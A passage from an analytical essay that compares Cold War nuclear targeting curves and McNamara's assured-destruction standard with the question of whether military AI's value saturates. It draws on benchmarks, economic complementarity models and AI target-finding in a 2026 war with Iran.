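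The 50 percent figure for industry may have been a planning convention before it became a standard for deterrence. Another of the August tables covers forces with 950, 1,200 and 1,400 Minutemen under expected conditions. All three aim at the same 215 urban-industrial targets and destroy exactly 50 percent of industry, while the number of military targets they can attack rises with the size of the force. Since the industrial figure never changes, it was probably an input. Planners seem to have assigned enough weapons to destroy half of Soviet industry and aimed the rest at military targets.

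### Where the 400 warheads came from

The planning figure of 400 warheads has a clearer source, McNamara's December 1964 memorandum. He tabulated the damage from 100 to 1,600 delivered warheads and wrote that beyond about 400 "we begin to encounter rapidly diminishing returns". Doubling the attack to 800 would raise the share of the population killed by about ten percentage points and industrial damage by three. He noted that after about 850 warheads, the targets would be towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

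His numbers, like Enthoven and Smith's, support 400 better for industry than for people, because the extra deaths fall off more evenly:

| Warheads added | Extra deaths per 100 warheads |
|---|---|
| 1st to 100th | 25 million |
| 101st to 200th | 21 million |
| 201st to 400th | 11 million |
| 401st to 800th | 6.5 million |
| 801st to 1,200th | 3.75 million |

The rate had already halved before 400, so someone looking only at deaths could as easily have chosen 200 or 800.

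McNamara used the figure of 400 warheads to decide where extra weapons should go, not to limit the size of the force. He wrote that once American missiles had struck the cities, bombers attacking military targets would kill about as many people through fallout as they would by bombing the remaining cities. They might as well attack the military targets and reduce the damage to the United States. The missile force he had authorised was much larger than was needed to deliver 400 warheads. He expected it to kill 105 million people, which corresponds to about 1,100 delivered warheads by interpolation in his table.

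He also calculated what it would take for each kind of weapon to attack the 150 largest cities by itself:

| Force acting alone | Number needed, existing Soviet defences | Five-year cost | Number needed, improved defences | Five-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman missiles | 540 | $2.6 billion | 950 | $4.5 billion |
| Polaris missiles | 640 | $4.0 billion | 800 | $6.2 billion |
| B-52 bombers with a new short-range missile | 160 | $1.8 billion | 500 | $5.4 billion |

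For Minuteman, the improved defences include interceptors around 15 cities and an attack by 300 Soviet missiles on the American silos. The Polaris figure of 800 assumes that the ten extra submarines McNamara specified would carry 16 missiles each. The United States planned to have all three kinds of weapon, in roughly the numbers each would need to do all or nearly all of the job alone. Destroying the 150 cities with Minutemen alone, against improved defences, would take 950 missiles. That nearly justifies 1,000, but only if the submarines and bombers are ignored.

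### Whether the percentages came from the curve

The percentages fit the curve less well than the figure of 400 does. On the Enthoven–Smith figures, about 180 to 290 warheads meet the population standard and fewer than 100 meet the industrial one, so both standards are met before the curve flattens. An analyst who wanted to stop where more warheads added little destruction would have set higher percentages, and would hardly have combined two that require such different numbers of warheads.

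A better version of the argument that the curve came first starts from the 1964 table, in which 400 warheads kill 28 percent of the population and destroy 74 percent of industry. The standard in the same memorandum, 25 percent of the population and more than two-thirds of industry, is just below both figures. McNamara may have set it slightly below what 400 warheads would do so that 400 would be enough.

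The later changes are also consistent with the view that officials adjusted the percentages to keep 400 warheads sufficient. If the Soviets had built fallout shelters for everyone, 400 warheads would have killed only 21 percent of the population, which meets a standard of 20 to 25 percent but not one of 25. After McNamara's staff redefined industry in 1965, he credited 400 warheads with destroying half of it, the share the standard then required. But McNamara did not give this as his reason, and the 30 percent figure of November 1963 doesn't fit, since 400 warheads would have fallen slightly short of it.

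A third possible source is the list of cities. The November 1963 objective included destroying 150 cities. According to the 1964 memorandum, the 150 largest Soviet cities would have 67 million people by 1970, or 27 percent of the population, and 69 percent of industrial capacity. McNamara rounded these shares to a quarter and two-thirds when he compared missiles and bombers. The 67 million is almost the same as the 68 million deaths he required in 1963, and the rounded shares nearly match the standard he set in 1964. He may therefore have started with the list of cities and derived the percentages from it.

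This would make the standard less arbitrary than a number picked at random, but someone would still have to decide how long the list should be, and neither the curve nor the list gives a reason to stop at 150. The Pentagon used 170 cities to estimate damage in 1961 and 215 urban-industrial targets in August 1963.

### Judging what would deter

Enthoven and Smith called the standard a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense", which the President, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. They did not claim that it came from their curve, though both had worked in the office that probably calculated the curve and had every reason to say so if the percentages had come from it. Acceptance in Washington showed that the judgment was politically workable, but it was no evidence that the threat would deter Soviet leaders.

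In 1964 McNamara estimated how much damage would end the Soviet Union as a society, a test that the Joint Chiefs had also used without giving numbers. He concluded that threatening this much damage would deter, because it would be "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation". That is plausible, but it means only that this much damage is enough. A government might also be deterred by the prospect of losing much less than its whole society.

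In a 1969 Foreign Affairs essay, written after he had left the White House, Bundy argued that political leaders would see in advance that any decision bringing even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities was a catastrophic blunder. He thought ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster without precedent, and a hundred on a hundred cities was unthinkable. By the 1964 count, the ten largest Soviet cities held about 20 million people, or 8 percent of the population. The hundred largest held 59 million, or 24 percent, which was about the level of destruction McNamara required as a minimum.

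The Pentagon's view of American losses was closer to Bundy's. According to Kaysen's summary of the August 1963 memorandum, McNamara's staff concluded that the United States could not build a force capable of a full first strike, because the Soviets would still be able to kill 30 million Americans, which the staff called unacceptably high. That was about 14 percent of the projected population. If 30 million deaths were too many for American leaders, it is not obvious why deterring Soviet leaders would require threatening 55 or 68 million.

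The best reply is that the two governments were in different positions. The Pentagon was asking whether the United States would start a war it had no pressing need to fight. Deterrence also has to work on a leader who believes that not attacking would be worse. In the draft for the fiscal 1968 budget, McNamara wrote that assured destruction should deter an aggressor even in a crisis that might otherwise drive him to war. A leader facing the loss of his allies or an imminent attack might accept risks he would reject in peacetime, and the United States had no way to measure how much risk he would accept. Since guessing too low could lead to nuclear war, McNamara had reason to choose a figure well above his best guess.

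How far above is again a matter of judgment, and the curve would not help a planner who looked for the point of diminishing returns. Ten warheads lie at the very beginning of the curve, where each additional one does the most damage, so he would pass Bundy's threshold long before returns diminished.

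## What saturation would mean for military AI

Analysts could draw the destruction curve because they could count both the warheads and the damage. A similar curve for military AI would need a measure of how much AI a force has and a measure of what that AI achieves in war. There are several possible measures of the first, each with problems, but no agreed unit for the second.

### What to count along the bottom

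The horizontal axis could be money, *compute* (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model), the model's capability, or the number of copies running at once.

Spending is easy to count, but the AI capability it buys changes within months. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol a score of 57 in November. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched in September, scored about the same, but Sol's cost per task was roughly 15 percent of Astra's. A curve drawn against dollars in September would therefore have been badly out of date ten or eleven weeks later. Enthoven's dollar axis had a similar weakness, since its meaning depended on what the Soviets did, but the price of a given AI capability falls even if no opponent does anything.

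Compute doesn't depend on prices, but a force can use it in several ways. It can train a better model, let one model work longer on a problem, or run the same model many times. Each use has its own returns, so there are several compute curves.

Capability seems like the natural choice. The best-known attempt to measure it on one scale is the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The index combines scores from many tests and statistically estimates each test's difficulty. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. The numbers have no meaning by themselves, and the scale has no maximum.

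The unit used to measure AI capability matters because it can change the shape of the curve. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. But when Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. If that relationship still holds, 14 points a year is a sevenfold annual increase in task length. The same progress would be linear in index points and exponential in task length, so a graph of military value against capability could look flat or steep depending on which unit the planner picked. Planners did not have this problem with warheads, which they could count.

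Capability is also more than one quantity. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that Astra scored 166 on Epoch's general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may score low on the index despite being very capable in their own field. This presumably applies to a program that only steers drones, which is the kind of AI an army might care about most.

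The number of running copies of an AI seems the closest equivalent to the number of warheads, but how much an extra copy adds depends heavily on the job. An extreme case is a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, such as designing an armour-piercing charge or finding a way to break a code. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), two of whom work at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, discuss such problems in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They estimate that a human team costs perhaps a million dollars for each long-shot idea, while AI can generate and test a thousand new algorithms for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents, so the AI would break even with the team if each attempt were about three million times less likely to succeed than one of the team's ideas.

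They base the first cost on salaries but give no source for the second, and the comparison assumes that the attempts have some chance of success. Still, if one success is enough, 99,999 failures do not matter. Generous and colleagues admit that no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer could discover. In planning a supply route, by contrast, the hundredth copy of an agent would probably find the same route as the first.

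### No single list of targets

The vertical axis is the harder one. The political scientist Erica Lonergan writes in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) that AI "is not a military capability in itself". She draws on Michael Horowitz, who calls AI a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than nuclear weapons. An army uses electricity to run radars, radios and workshops, and each of these is useful in its own way.

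Lonergan sorts current and likely military uses of AI into four broad groups. The right-hand column gives one way a planner might try to measure each.

| Use of AI | A possible measure |
|---|---|
| Collecting and analysing intelligence | Share of enemy units found |
| Supporting decisions | Hours saved, or share of decisions that turn out well |
| Guiding weapons such as drones | Targets destroyed per weapon fired |
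| Attacking and defending computer networks | Systems broken into, or attacks stopped |

These measures cannot be converted into one another at a fixed rate. An hour saved in planning might make no difference on a quiet day but save a battalion during a retreat. The nuclear analysts had only two measures, population and industry, and even those curves flattened at different points.

Electricity also shows how a technology can saturate in every existing use and keep gaining value overall. Once a room is bright enough, more light is useless, but households with enough light went on to buy refrigerators. In a simple model, each extra unit of AI capability completely satisfies one military use and makes the next one possible. The total then depends on how valuable the later uses are:

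- If each new use is worth as much as the last, total value rises in a straight line.
- If the second use is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the total grows without limit but ever more slowly.
- If each new use is worth half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the value of the first use.

Nobody can tell which of these describes military AI, because it depends on uses that haven't been invented yet. Nuclear planners, by contrast, had a list of Soviet cities, so they could calculate what the 900th warhead would do before anyone built it.

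A planner could avoid adding up AI's separate military uses by plotting the chance of winning a war on the vertical axis. That chance cannot exceed 100 percent, so the curve has to flatten eventually. But the chance of winning also depends on what the opponent has, including its AI, so each opponent needs a separate curve, which shifts when that opponent improves. Wars between well-armed states are also too rare to provide the data for estimating these curves.

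### Three kinds of saturation

People who claim that military AI will saturate could mean any of these:

- A *task ceiling*: a system performs a defined task as well as anything possibly could.
- A *value plateau*: better performance is possible but no longer changes the outcome.
- *Sufficiency against an opponent*: one side has enough to secure a stated outcome, whatever the other side has.

Noughts and crosses has a task ceiling because a simple program can play it perfectly, and extra compute cannot make it play better. Perfect play also guarantees at least a draw against any opponent, however intelligent, so the program has sufficiency if its owner needs only a draw.

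In other games, reaching the ceiling is not sufficient to win. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player can always win by taking one match and then leaving a multiple of four after each turn. A program that moves second can therefore play perfectly and still lose to another perfect program.

Few military tasks have a ceiling this definite. A program could recognise every vehicle in a fixed set of photographs, but an enemy can change the task by covering its vehicles with netting.

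Value plateaus are easier to find. Suppose an AI program steers an interceptor whose warhead destroys anything within 5 metres. If the aiming errors follow a bell curve in each direction, the chance of destroying the target is

chance = 1 − e^(−R² ÷ 2s²)

where R is the 5-metre radius and s is the typical aiming error (the standard deviation). The middle column below shows what happens as the program improves against a target that flies steadily. In the right-hand column the target dodges, which adds another 5 metres of typical error that the program can't predict. (All the numbers are invented.)

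| Program's typical error | Steady target destroyed | Dodging target destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 39% | 22% |
| 2.5 m | 86% | 33% |
| 1.25 m | More than 99.9% | 38% |
| 0.6 m | More than 99.9% | 39% |

Against the steady target, halving the error from 1.25 metres achieves nothing, although the program is still getting more accurate. This is a value plateau without a task ceiling. It isn't sufficiency either, because once the opponent starts dodging, the share of targets the same program destroys levels off at 39 percent. Better aiming will not raise that share, but learning to predict how targets dodge might.

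Ordinary users of AI also report plateaus. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic's strongest public model would not be appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, though he thought it worth having for long, difficult or complex tasks. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits the electricity example, since a plateau in everyday uses doesn't rule out gains in hard ones.

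Nuclear weapons, rather than AI, are the clearest candidate for sufficiency against an opponent. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a huge economic and conventional lead from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The invader would need a first strike that destroyed practically all the rival's weapons, or a perfect defence against any that survived. Neither could be tested realistically before a war, and the rival could respond with decoys, random movements, new ways of delivering warheads, and command systems kept off any outside network.

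If Fearon is right, a well-protected nuclear force is enough for a country to prevent an invasion, whatever AI its rival has. But we can't infer from this how much AI the country needs for anything else, such as a limited war at sea.

Generous and colleagues are less confident. They doubt that any credible change to existing nuclear systems would protect against every weakness AI might find, and they think constant innovation would more safely preserve the ability to retaliate. If so, a country has to keep improving its force as its opponent's AI improves, and it never reaches a point where it has enough. The two sides disagree about whether a defender can cheaply counter each new threat. Fearon's case is stronger for a large, varied arsenal than for a small one that relies on one kind of weapon.

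The table compares the examples.

| Example | Task ceiling | Value plateau | Sufficiency against an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a draw |
| The match game, moving second | Yes | Yes | No, a perfect first player always wins |
| The interceptor | No, the error can keep shrinking | Yes | No, the target can start to dodge |
| A secure nuclear force facing better AI | No | No, better AI may still help elsewhere | Yes, against invasion, if Fearon is right |

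McNamara's argument about cities made two claims. Damage to industry levelled off as more warheads landed (a value plateau), and a larger Soviet arsenal would not change this as long as enough American warheads got through (sufficiency). An argument that military AI saturates has to establish the plateau and sufficiency separately, because a better model could add nothing against today's opponent and still be needed next year if the opponent improves.

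### When a test runs out

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems for comparing AI models. When models score close to 100 percent, the benchmark can show little further improvement, even if the models keep getting better.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a good example. It began as 50 research-level mathematics problems, some of which could take an expert weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, set a record of 13 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement claimed that the model "saturates" the test with 98 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes 43 remaining problems, two of them public, so 98 percent is presumably 40 of the 41 private problems.

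Epoch's index kept rising over the same period. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates a model's index value to its expected score. With only four models to fit, a rough version for Tier 4 is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.36 × (index − 155.6)))

The table compares it with the reported scores. The 75 and 88 percent figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

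| Model | Epoch index | Tier 4 score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 150 | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 159 | About 75% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 88% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 98% | 98% |

The index rose by a little over eight points from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5, and the test score rose by about 62. The index rose by more than seven points from GPT-5.5 to Astra, but the test score rose by only 23. If the formula held, a model with an index of 170 would solve an average of 40.8 of the 41 problems, and a model at 180 would solve nearly all 41. Both would usually get a perfect score despite being ten index points apart, which is half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

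The rise on Tier 4 is also not quite as steep as it looks. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. GPT-5 Pro was tested before these changes, and the later models after them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

Epoch had already prepared a harder test. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* counts 652 that are still open. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems 68 of these problems, with a budget of $300 per problem for each system. To score, a system had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs automatically. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 percent, though it had scored near the top of the easier mathematics test. Neither score marks a limit, and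 a larger budget might raise the lower one.

Something similar is happening in robotics, which is closer to military use. Artificial Analysis is trialing a test of how well language models plan and act in the physical world. In November 2026 the top three models it named scored 79, 78 and 75, and its staff were already adding harder tasks.

But the rising index doesn't prove that value is rising. Epoch builds it from benchmarks, looks for new ones that models have not yet exhausted, and uses a scale with no maximum, so the index can keep rising as long as someone can write a harder test. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Where a job has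 a minimum standard like this, the curve may start flat, as it did for the defended city, where the first warheads achieved nothing.

### Returns to more compute

Diminishing returns do not imply an upper bound, so gains can continue even if each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before. For AI, an apparent bound may apply to only one way of spending compute.

The gain from running the same model repeatedly does seem to have a limit. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 57 percent after eight attempts and 97 percent after 32. If it has no chance of solving a problem, 32 attempts are no better than one. The share of problems solved therefore levels off at the share the model can solve at all.

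Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* measured this on the easier FrontierMath problems by pooling 127 runs of various models. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 together solved 46 percent of the problems, but only one that none of the other runs solved. Sixteen runs of ChatGPT Agent solved 49 percent, including 14 problems that none of the other runs solved. Epoch's likely explanation is that only ChatGPT Agent had a web search tool. In Hoag's terms, repeating GPT-5 was like sending more missiles to cities already hit, while adding the search tool was like adding new cities to the target list.

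The title's limit of 70 percent held only for the models of the time. The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on the same tiers in 2026. Some of the gain may come from Epoch's corrections, which changed 123 of those problems and removed five, because the uncorrected test could mark right answers wrong. Even so, the result suggests that a curve can flatten for one generation of models without having reached a permanent limit.

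These measurements cover repeated runs, not training compute, and they can't show whether returns to compute continue forever. A hypothetical example shows how shrinking returns can matter a great deal in one use and hardly at all in another. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the chance that an AI system makes a fatal mistake at any step of a mission, starting from 5 percent.

| Compute | Chance of a fatal mistake per step | 20-step missions that succeed | 200-step missions that succeed |
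|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 36% | Less than 0.01% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 1.25% | 78% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.625% | 88% | 29% |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds less than the last for the short mission, so its curve appears to flatten, but adds more than the last for the long one. A force that needs only short missions might reasonably stop at 100 units of compute, about where long missions start to become possible.

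## The case that AI's military value levels off

AI could keep getting more capable while its military value levels off, because an army can't fight with intelligence alone. The argument has three premises:

- Military results need inputs that AI does not supply, such as munitions, sensors, aircraft and ships.
- Intelligence is a poor substitute for these inputs.
- Armed forces cannot get more of them quickly.

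If all three are true, each improvement in AI adds less military value than the one before, and the total approaches a limit. McNamara's industrial curve flattened because few Soviet factories worth hitting were left, whereas a curve for military AI would flatten because the attacker had too few weapons to act on what the AI found.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists often ask how much one more worker or machine adds when everything else stays the same. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed asking the same about intelligence in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He gave the example of an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little from hiring more pilots. Similarly, more AI capability yields little without the other inputs that intelligence depends on, which are called its *complements*.

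He imagined an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejected both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. The left-hand column below lists the five limits he expected it to face. The military examples are illustrations.

| Limit on what intelligence can do | Possible military example |
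|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | A ship needs days or weeks to cross an ocean |
| Missing data | No sensor can see inside a deep bunker |
| Intrinsic complexity | Small accidents decide whether an attack succeeds |
| Constraints from people | Commanders must check that a target is military |
| Physical laws | A warhead of a given size destroys a limited area |

Amodei thought most of these limits would weaken with time. They would constrain AI heavily at first, but it would then find ways around them, such as by designing better instruments to collect the missing data. Only the limits set by physical laws would be permanent. His essay therefore supports a plateau in the short run but casts doubt on one in the long run. He expected the same limits to slow AI self-improvement, which the next section discusses.

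### Weak links in the economy

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) models this idea mathematically by dividing the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. The physical sector consists of effectors, meaning anything that acts on the world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence makes effectors less wasteful, but once an excavator digs as fast as its shovel can move, a smarter controller cannot make it dig faster.

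Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, divide the economy into many essential tasks. Total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task, which they call a weak link, so it would stay finite even with unlimited amounts of everything else.

Both models depend on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Output has a limit only if the elasticity is below 1, in which case the inputs are complements and even an infinite amount of one gives a finite result. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average estimate in a review of many studies, and also cite two more recent studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They also point out that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent to 3 percent since 2000, although computing power has grown enormously. We would expect this if computing and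 other inputs were complements.

These estimates come from machines and workers in the civilian economy, not from AI and munitions. A missile and a target-finding program are probably complements, since neither destroys anything by itself. But the argument also requires a numerical estimate of how strongly they complement each other, because that determines how high the limit is.

### A model with fixed munitions

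In a simple model, military output depends on two inputs:

output = 2KA ÷ (K + A)

K stands for munitions, sensors and platforms (the aircraft, ships and vehicles that carry weapons), and A stands for AI capability. This is a special case of Kording and Marinescu's formula, with equal weights on the two inputs and an elasticity of one half. In the table, K stays at 1 while A grows.

| A | Output | Gain from doubling A | Gain from doubling K |
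|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 5% | 83% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.5% | 98% |

However large A becomes, output never passes 2. When K and A are equal, doubling either one raises output by the same amount. Once A reaches 100, doubling the AI adds almost nothing, while doubling the missiles almost doubles output. This is a value plateau, but it doesn't make the force sufficient, because an opponent with more missiles can still do more.

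The result is very sensitive to the elasticity. K is again 1 in the next table, and the inputs again have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when A is 10 | Output when A is 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.41 | 3.72 | 5.04 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | None |

If the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, AI is hardly worth improving after the first tenfold increase, but if it is 0.7, output is only about three-quarters of the way to its limit after a hundredfold increase. Both values count as poor substitution, so the second premise can be true even if the plateau comes too late to affect what anyone should buy.

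The model above also assumes equal weights, so intelligence accounts for half of output at the start and the limit is 2. When the elasticity is one half, the limit is 1 ÷ (1 − s), where s is intelligence's starting share of output. If that share were 90 percent, as it might be in intelligence analysis, the limit would be 10. Charles Jones (2026) used the same logic in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* to estimate that infinite software would make Americans only about 2 percent richer, because software is 2 percent of the American economy.

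### When AI builds the weapons

One objection is that K will not stay fixed, because AI might design cheaper missiles, plan factories and control the robots that work in them. Suppose each tenfold increase in AI capability leads to 50% more weapons (an invented figure).

| A | K | Output | Output if K had stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.61 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 4.40 | 1.98 |
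| 1,000 | 3.375 | 6.73 | 2.00 |

Now each tenfold increase adds more than the last, and the plateau disappears. But the planner still has to wait for the factories, and recent experience suggests this will take a long time. A Tomahawk cruise missile takes at least 34 months to produce, according to The Indian Express' *Trump's war with Iran may leave the US waiting years*. The manufacturer of THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, plans to raise annual capacity from 96 to 400, but the American stock is not expected to recover until the end of 2029.

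Software spreads much faster. The American military's main AI program for finding targets, the Maven Smart System, reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that it had more than 100,000 by September 2026. A Tomahawk ordered when Maven had 20,000 users would arrive in about March 2028. K is therefore practically fixed during a war of a few weeks, but not over a decade of competition.

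Economists disagree about how long weak links last. When Jones and Tonetti project past automation forward, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take these weak links.

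In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), complementarity doesn't keep bottleneck tasks from being automated. If automation stopped at some level, machines would still be improving at the next task about as fast as at the tasks they already did, so eventually a machine would be cheaper there too. Automation therefore can't stop before it is complete. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), also expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows, and predicts annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

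These forecasts cover whole economies, so they offer little evidence about any particular weapon. For armed forces, the main question is whether AI can speed up the slowest steps in making munitions before the munitions are needed in a war.

A second reply concerns the enemy's force. Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because breaking one link can disable a whole chain. In the model, an enemy with K and A both at 1 loses 82 percent of its output if it loses 90 percent of either input, compared with 57 percent if the elasticity were 2. So the stronger the complementarity, the less AI adds to one's own force and the more it might achieve by finding something the enemy cannot do without. A plateau in what AI helps a force produce is therefore not evidence of a plateau in what it can help a force destroy. The clearest case is attacks on software, which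 a later section covers.

### Target-finding in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 offers a rough test, because finding targets had become much faster but building missiles had not. Maven, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map. AI models mark possible targets, and the program then suggests aircraft or weapons to strike each one.

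*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, credits the system with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

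An opinion article in Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, relays two larger claims. According to the Washington Post, Maven could process 5,000 targets a day once it included language models, compared with fewer than 100 before AI. Palantir's chief technology officer said that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, while one person did equivalent work in two weeks in 2026.

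By comparison, the White House's total for actual strikes was more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

| Measure | Before AI | With Maven | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst time to prepare 1,000 targets | 1,300 to 2,600 person-weeks | 2 person-weeks | 650- to 1,300-fold |
| People in a targeting team | More than 2,000 | About 20 | About 100-fold |
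| Targets processed per day | Fewer than 100 | 5,000 | More than 50-fold |
| Targets struck on the first day | About 100 | More than 1,000 | About tenfold |
| Targets struck per day over 38 days | About 100 | About 340 | Three- to fourfold |

The improvement shrinks as the measures move from the software toward actual strikes, as the model predicts. But the top rows are the least reliable, since one comes from an executive of the company that sells Maven and another compares an exercise with a war. The figure of 100 strikes a day is also only implied, and it was a maximum, so the last row understates the improvement if the earlier forces could not have sustained that rate.

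The slower pace also need not be due to a shortage of munitions. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate that strikes settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Commanders usually prepare the targets for an opening attack long in advance, so the first day would have been the busiest even with unlimited missiles.

### What ran short

American forces used up missiles in the Iran war far faster than they could replace them. They fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks in 38 days, according to Military Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore* (2026), which cites CSIS. The Pentagon had bought an average of 86 a year over the previous decade, so this was nearly 12 years of purchases. *US at risk of running out of missiles* (Cohen and Bertrand, 2026) reported that about half of the THAAD and Patriot interceptors were gone by late April.

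Yet CSIS concluded that the United States had enough munitions for any plausible scenario in Iran. Its concern was a war with China in the next few years. The Pentagon and the White House denied that there was a shortage. So the Iran war is good evidence that AI doesn't supply missiles, but weaker evidence that a lack of missiles limited the strikes on Iran.

The inputs were also less fixed than the model assumes. Ynetnews' *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets* reported that by July the military had replaced many of its cruise missiles with guided bombs and shorter-range weapons, partly because the targets were now closer to the coast. Maven may have helped make the stocks last longer, since its weapon recommendations account for stock levels, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.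 Saving missiles this way raises output for a given K, but only until every missile is used as effectively as possible.

After two weeks of renewed strikes around the Strait of Hormuz, the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, told the White House that the targets were "mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report summarised in Güngör (2026), *CENTCOM chief advised halt of Iran strikes due to 'exhausted' targets*. This is the war's closest example of the flat of the destruction curve, but the campaign aimed only to stop Iran attacking ships, and a wider war would have had a longer target list.

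General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also warned that interceptors were running low and that Iranian retaliation could reach American troops and allies. The shortage reportedly led President Trump to call off a larger attack (Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Munitions Crisis*, 2026). If so, a complement did limit the use of force, but it was a defensive weapon that has little to do with finding targets in Iran. Park (2026), in *Munition Inventories*, found that by November some stocks were in good shape and a few were critically short.

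Human review was probably the tightest limit on targeting. If checking a target properly took one person an hour, 1,000 targets a day would need 125 people on eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 would need 625. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that operators had very little time to review the intelligence and that mistakes would follow.

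On the first day of the war a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children. News reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. One strike can't show whether AI raises or lowers the error rate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

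The number of strikes also matters only if the strikes are worth something. O'Connor wrote that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few oil tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. He may be right, but we don't know how the war would have gone without AI, and bombing may be a poor way to achieve what Trump wanted.

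### Israeli systems in Gaza

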